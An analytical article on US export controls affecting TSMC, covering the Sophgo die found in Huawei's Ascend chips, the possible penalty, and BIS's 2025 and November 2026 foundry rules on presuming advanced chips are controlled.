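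In August, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had analysed the newer Ascend 910C. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC responded that the processor contained the same die TechInsights had examined in October 2024, and that production and sales had stopped since then. This is consistent with a die bank, a stockpile that would let Huawei keep launching products with TSMC silicon long after TSMC had stopped making it.

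The statement about September 2020 is accurate if "supply" means selling to Huawei directly. Huawei may still have received TSMC chips after that date, as the annual report acknowledges.

### Should TSMC have noticed?

Heim argues that the design was clearly for AI, so TSMC should have refused to make the chip for any company headquartered in China, especially since such a customer might pass it on to Huawei. SemiAnalysis blames TSMC's "weak end customer checks".

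The available figures support Heim's point about the design. According to Patel, Nishball and Xie, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which contains 384 Ascend 910Cs, performs 300,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. With two dies in each 910C, that makes about 391 trillion per die:

TPP ≈ 391 × 16 ≈ 6,250

performance density ≈ 6,250 ÷ 665.61 ≈ 9.4

Both values exceed the limits of 4,800 and 5.92 in 3A090.a. If Huawei ran the dies at their designed speed, TSMC needed a licence under the October 2023 rule to send them to any customer in China, whether or not it knew of a link to Huawei. TSMC's argument about limited visibility answers the charge that it knowingly supplied Huawei, but does not explain why it made such a powerful chip for Sophgo.

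A false declaration by Sophgo might explain this. To use the exclusion for chips not meant for data centres, Sophgo would only have had to understate the die's speed by about a quarter and describe it as, for example, a video-analysis chip. TSMC could not easily have checked the speed, and there is no public evidence of what Sophgo declared.

Even so, the size of the die gave TSMC reason to ask about it. BIS's quick method, with the transistor density from BIS's own example, gives about 60 billion transistors for this die, above the 50 billion in the warning sign for foundries. The true number may be lower, but TSMC could not have cleared the die without a closer look. The warning sign also requires high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which needs a very wide interface on the processor. An engineer studying the layout might recognise that interface.

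TSMC also had some experience with Huawei's designs, because it had made the original Ascend 910 until the cut-off in 2020. It is not known how closely the later die resembled the original. If they were very similar, TSMC could have noticed this from its own files.

The size of the order is harder to judge, because about $500 million of wafers seems a lot for a designer of specialised AI chips, but Sophgo's links with Bitmain may have made it a more credible buyer than an unknown start-up. A company secretly buying for Huawei would also have avoided the kind of publicity that reportedly led TSMC to suspend Biren.

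Patel, Kourabi and colleagues believe that Huawei has also had its data-centre CPU made on TSMC's 5 nm process and has used shell companies to have networking chips made there. They blame poor screening, but offer less evidence than they do for the Ascend, whose die investigators could examine.

The case that TSMC's checks were inadequate is stronger than the case that it knew the chips were for Huawei, because the die's size and the customer's nationality were available to it before production began. Only TSMC's records and the US investigation can show whether it asked the right questions and received false answers, or did not ask.

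### The investigation and the possible penalty

In April 2025, two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it, according to BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. They said the figure came from export regulations that allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. Using SemiAnalysis's estimate of $500 million, the maximum fine would be $1 billion.

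Several later accounts reported the possible fine as fact. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote a week later that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", which they described as twice what the company had profited, although the maximum fine depends on the value of the sales, not the profit. Notebookcheck also wrote that TSMC had been fined. As of April 2025, there had been no public action against TSMC, and Taiwan's economy minister, Kuo Jyh-huei, said that month that his ministry had received no notice of a fine.

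The Commerce Department usually starts by sending the company a "proposed charging letter", which gives the dates and value of the alleged violations and the formula for the penalty. The company then has 30 days to respond. Many cases end in a settlement, and two companies that sold goods to Huawei paid far less than double the value of the alleged violations. The hard-drive maker Seagate settled in 2023, and the German company Bosch agreed to its penalty in 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*).

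| Company | Value of the sales | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | over $1.1 billion | $300 million | about 27% |
| Bosch | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |
| TSMC (possible) | about $500 million (estimate) | $1 billion or more | about 200% |

TSMC would pay about $136 million at Seagate's rate and $250 million at Bosch's. A $1 billion penalty would mean that the department had either demanded the maximum or valued the transactions at well over $500 million.

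Officials had reasons to be strict. Jeffrey Kessler, President Trump's nominee to oversee export controls, told senators in February 2025 that reports of TSMC chips going to Huawei were "a huge concern". In March, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a dramatic increase in fines. But the administration was also negotiating over trade with Taiwan, and TSMC had just announced that it would invest a further $100 billion in the United States.

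CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, published in September 2026, reports that penalties in other cases have since risen and that pending legislation could raise them further. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reported an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties over the Biden administration. The statement was about a Singaporean company, Megaspeed, and did not mention TSMC. As of early December 2026, neither the Commerce Department nor TSMC is known to have announced a charge or a settlement. The investigation may still be open, or it may have ended without a penalty.

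## From checking specifications to presuming that a chip is controlled

The letter of November 2024 bound only TSMC, and reportedly covered only AI accelerators and graphics processors. By mid-January 2025 BIS had issued two sets of rules that applied to every company. The first dealt mainly with chipmaking equipment and memory, and the second changed what a foundry has to establish before it ships almost any modern processor. BIS tightened the second set in November 2026, and TSMC again stopped some shipments to Chinese designers.

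### The package of December 2024

BIS released the first set on 2 December 2024. The main rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), covered equipment and memory, and a companion rule added about 140 organisations to the Entity List.

BIS aimed most of this at factories in China. New foreign direct product rules extended US licence requirements to certain chipmaking machines built in other countries. BIS also added a new footnote to the Entity List entries of sixteen organisations that it believed supported, or could support, China's production of advanced chips. In January 2025 it extended the related controls to any plant that a supplier knows is producing advanced logic or memory chips, whether or not the plant is listed. These measures made it harder for Chinese foundries, the obvious alternative to TSMC, to expand,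 but they did not stop Chinese designers from ordering from TSMC.

The control on HBM affected TSMC's design customers. It covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package or stack, so a 100-square-millimetre stack is covered if it delivers more than 200 gigabytes per second. Sending such memory to China requires a licence unless an exception applies.

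The effect on a designer depends on where the chip is packaged. The memory control does not apply to a package that combines HBM with a processor and mainly does processing, so a Chinese designer could still receive a TSMC-made processor already packaged with HBM, provided the processor itself stayed within the US limits. A designer that planned to buy bare dies from TSMC and add the memory in China now had to obtain the HBM under the new control. Attaching a token logic die to the memory does not exempt it, because the control also covers HBM fixed to a die that serves only as its interface.

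### The presumption of January 2025

Before 2025, a foundry could generally rely on what its customer said about a chip unless it had reason to doubt it. BIS (2025) reversed this in the foundry due diligence rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025 and required compliance from 31 January. A foundry must now presume that an advanced chip exceeds the limits in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres.

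BIS had found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, the figure in its 2023 warning sign for foundries, could exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die just under that figure and have a packaging company build it into a more powerful product. A foundry that did the packaging itself was still not fully protected, since its contract might forbid it to analyse the customer's design file. BIS therefore chose two criteria that do not depend on the customer's honesty: the process node, which the foundry always knows, and the number of transistors, which it can establish together with the packaging company.

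For each order, a foundry such as TSMC has to work through these steps:

1. **Check the node.** The presumption applies to logic chips made at 16/14 nm or below, and to any logic chip with non-planar transistors.
2. **Check the designer.** If BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorised", its data sheet is enough to show that the chip's TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a.
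3. **Count the transistors, if the foundry does the packaging.** It can certify that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion. The packaging must take place outside Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo.
4. **Get a count from the packaging company, if another firm does the work.** The same limit applies, and the firm must be on a list of approved companies.
5. **Otherwise, treat the chip as a restricted AI processor.** For delivery to China this means a licence application that BIS will presumably deny.

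The count includes every advanced logic die in the package, regardless of who made it. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for deliveries in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text gives no figure for 2028.

This test would have caught the die that TSMC made for Sophgo and that was later found in Huawei's Ascend 910B. At the A100's transistor density of about 65 million per square millimetre, a die of that size would have more than 43 billion transistors. TSMC would have needed a licence to send it to Sophgo, whatever Sophgo had declared about its speed. Biren's BR104, with about 38.5 billion transistors, was below the threshold for the 2023 warning sign but above the limit in the new test.

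The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies. A designer that already has its chips can classify them by their actual performance when it sells them. The presumption also does not cover finished servers and other computers.

### Approved and authorised designers

The first list of approved designers contained 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, the Taiwanese firms MediaTek and Realtek, and less obvious names such as Boeing and the payments company Block. The list of approved packaging companies had 24, including TSMC. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot join either list. According to BIS, they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

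"Authorised" designers are an intermediate group. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country whose export controls BIS trusts, and neither they nor their ultimate parent may be located in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Their chips do not need a transistor count, but they must give the foundry information about themselves. Every quarter, the foundry reports each designer's name and address to BIS, along with the products and quantities sold. The foundry also completes a vetting form with questions such as whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" to any of them counts as a red flag.

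BIS meant this status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have kept the status only if it had applied for approval, and for no more than 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers.

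### A Chinese phone chip under the 2025 rule

Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs a phone processor and orders it from TSMC on a 5 nm node. The die measures 120 square millimetres and holds about 150 million transistors per square millimetre, or 18 billion in total. It has no HBM. Its AI unit performs 60 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 480, less than a third of the lowest threshold in 3A090.

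TSMC must nevertheless presume that this is a restricted data-centre chip. The designer's data sheet cannot overcome that presumption, because a Chinese company can be neither approved nor authorised. But if TSMC packages the chip in Taiwan, it can certify that the chip has 18 billion transistors and ship it without a licence. A packaging company on the approved list can do the same. If the designer instead sends the wafers to an unapproved company in China, nobody can provide a valid count, and TSMC needs a licence even though anyone can buy a phone containing the chip.

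The 2025 rule therefore mostly restricted which companies could package ordinary Chinese chips. BIS estimated that it would add only 375 licence applications a year across all companies.

### What the transistor count could miss

A chip can pass the transistor test and still exceed the limits in 3A090. For example, half of an Nvidia A100 has about 27 billion transistors, and 3A090.a still covers it. The quick estimate from the die's area gives 37 billion, which would stop the order, but a count with design software would be below the 30 billion threshold.

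Passing the test removes the presumption that such a chip is controlled, but a foundry that knows the chip's real performance still needs a licence to ship it. The foundry may not know, however, and a dishonest customer could get moderately powerful AI chips past the test, then connect many of them in a data centre. BIS thought it "very unlikely" that a chip under the limit would be an advanced AI chip. That may be true of chips in general, but it is less reassuring when a customer has designed its chip to pass the test.

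### The rule of November 2026

BIS closed this route through a foundry change in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mostly about other matters. The rule restricts the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-owned customers. BIS (2026) left the foundry change out of its announcement on 15 November, and the rule took effect four days later.

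Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the change depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. 이 (2026), in the Korean newspaper ETNews article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that a foundry can no longer use either transistor count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, in another country on the US lists of concern, or in one of the five newly added countries, which leaves only approved or authorised status. An independent designer in Singapore can still apply for approval, but one with a Chinese parent cannot, so a Chinese parent cannot avoid the restriction by moving its design company abroad.

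The Shenzhen phone chip has not changed, but its legal position has:

| Step | From 31 January 2025 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Made at 16/14 nm or below? | yes, presumption applies | yes, presumption applies |
| Approved or authorised designer? | no | no |
| TSMC packages it and counts 18 billion transistors | presumption overcome | route closed |
| Approved packaging company counts 18 billion | presumption overcome | route closed |
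| Delivery to China | no licence needed | licence needed |

TSMC cannot rebut the presumption by citing the chip's low TPP, because it has no accepted way to prove that figure. It also cannot rely on the fact that the chip is for phones, because the chip is presumed to be for data centres.

### TSMC stops shipments again

On 19 November the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. The next day a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), cited two people familiar with TSMC's instructions. They said TSMC was halting affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US export licence. Chinese designers could generally still use the 28 nm and 40 nm processes if their chips had no HBM and needed no advanced packaging.

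The second condition goes further than the presumption, which does not cover ordinary 28 nm chips. It is a sensible precaution because the TPP limit of 4,800 applies to every node, and a designer could use advanced packaging to combine several weak dies into one product that exceeds that limit.

TSMC also told staff to look more closely at where a customer operates, who its parent and major shareholders are, who packages the chips and what route they take. These checks cover orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. The pause may have affected some non-Chinese companies. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had put deliveries to several Chinese and non-Chinese designers on hold while it reviewed them.

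In an email to Reuters on 20 November, TSMC said that it knew of the new rules, would comply with them "as applicable", and does not comment on market rumours. It did not confirm the instructions. As of early December, neither TSMC nor the US government is known to have announced a licence for any of the affected customers.

The same Reuters story cited a person with direct knowledge who said that some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7 nm process before 19 November, two years after the letter that reportedly stopped such work. Reuters could not verify how those chips were made. BIS may have allowed particular products, since the January 2025 rule preserved exemptions it had granted from earlier licence requirements of this kind. The designers may also have kept their chips under 30 billion transistors, which would mean that the test was letting AI chips through.

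### Easier terms for Nvidia's H200

While BIS was tightening the rules for chips designed by Chinese companies, it relaxed them for some American designs. In January 2026, BIS (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the applicant meets certain conditions. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

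This applies only to exports from the United States, so it does not cover a delivery from TSMC in Taiwan to a designer in China, even if the chip is far weaker than an H200. An application to export an H200 from the United States to China can therefore get a more favourable review than one to ship the Shenzhen phone chip from Taiwan, unless BIS decides to treat phone chips more leniently. TSMC can still benefit indirectly, because it manufactures Nvidia's processors.

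### China's share of TSMC's business

TSMC's Chinese business did not collapse after the first controls, according to its own figures. Customers with headquarters in China accounted for 11% of its revenue in 2022, 12% in 2023, 11% in 2024 and less than 10% in 2025. Total revenue grew from about $76 billion in 2022 to $90 billion in 2024, so Chinese customers paid TSMC more in dollars in 2024 than in 2022. AI processors were evidently a small part of what they bought. The rule of November 2026 affects a much larger part because it does not distinguish between AI chips and phone chips. Its effect could first appear in TSMC's results for the fourth quarter of 2026.

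TSMC's plant in Nanjing, which makes 28 nm and 16 nm chips, depends on American equipment and parts. The United States let the plant import them under a standing permission until the end of 2025, then gave TSMC a licence for 2026 that has to be renewed annually. The presumption that a chip is controlled also covers deliveries within a country, so it should apply to 16 nm chips that the plant makes for Chinese designers. It does not cover the plant's 28 nm chips.

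Switching to Samsung no longer helps customers much, because the new restriction applies to every foundry, unlike the letter of November 2024. 이 reports concern in South Korea about Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies. Six of the 24 firms on the approved packaging list are Korean, and their certificates are now useless for these customers.

That leaves Chinese foundries, above all SMIC. Biren already stresses its domestic supply chain, but there is little public evidence yet that designers are moving because of the November rule. A designer that moves from TSMC to SMIC has to redo its chip's layout, since each foundry's process requires its own. SMIC also has to divide its limited advanced capacity between Huawei and other customers, under equipment controls that BIS tightened in December 2024.

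### Did the gap justify the rule?

The United States had decided in 2022 that Chinese companies should not obtain powerful AI chips from foreign foundries, yet three years later a Chinese designer could still order an advanced chip without a licence if it kept the transistor count low enough. The reported concern is that Chinese investors set up companies in Southeast Asia and divide designs into chips below the limit. The Republican congressman John Moolenaar had called in August 2026 for this gap to be closed. BIS argues that the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use production in third countries. After the Huawei case, it is hard to argue that foundries can be trusted to spot every false customer.

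The objection to the rule is that it catches many chips that have nothing to do with training AI models. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, points to processors for phones, televisions and cars, and notes that the 16 nm and 14 nm nodes are a decade old. He writes that designers must now prove that their chips do not break the export rules. The rule is stricter for Chinese designers, who need a licence whatever proof they offer, even if TSMC has counted the transistors itself.

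The objection seems right about the rule's breadth. A phone processor with 18 billion transistors and no HBM is easy to tell apart from half an A100, and TSMC can check both features when it packages the chip. BIS could have lowered the transistor limit for Chinese designers, or kept the count for chips without HBM. Some AI processors don't use HBM, so the second option would have left a gap, but a smaller one. Licences could have much the same effect if BIS granted them quickly for phone and car chips. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.
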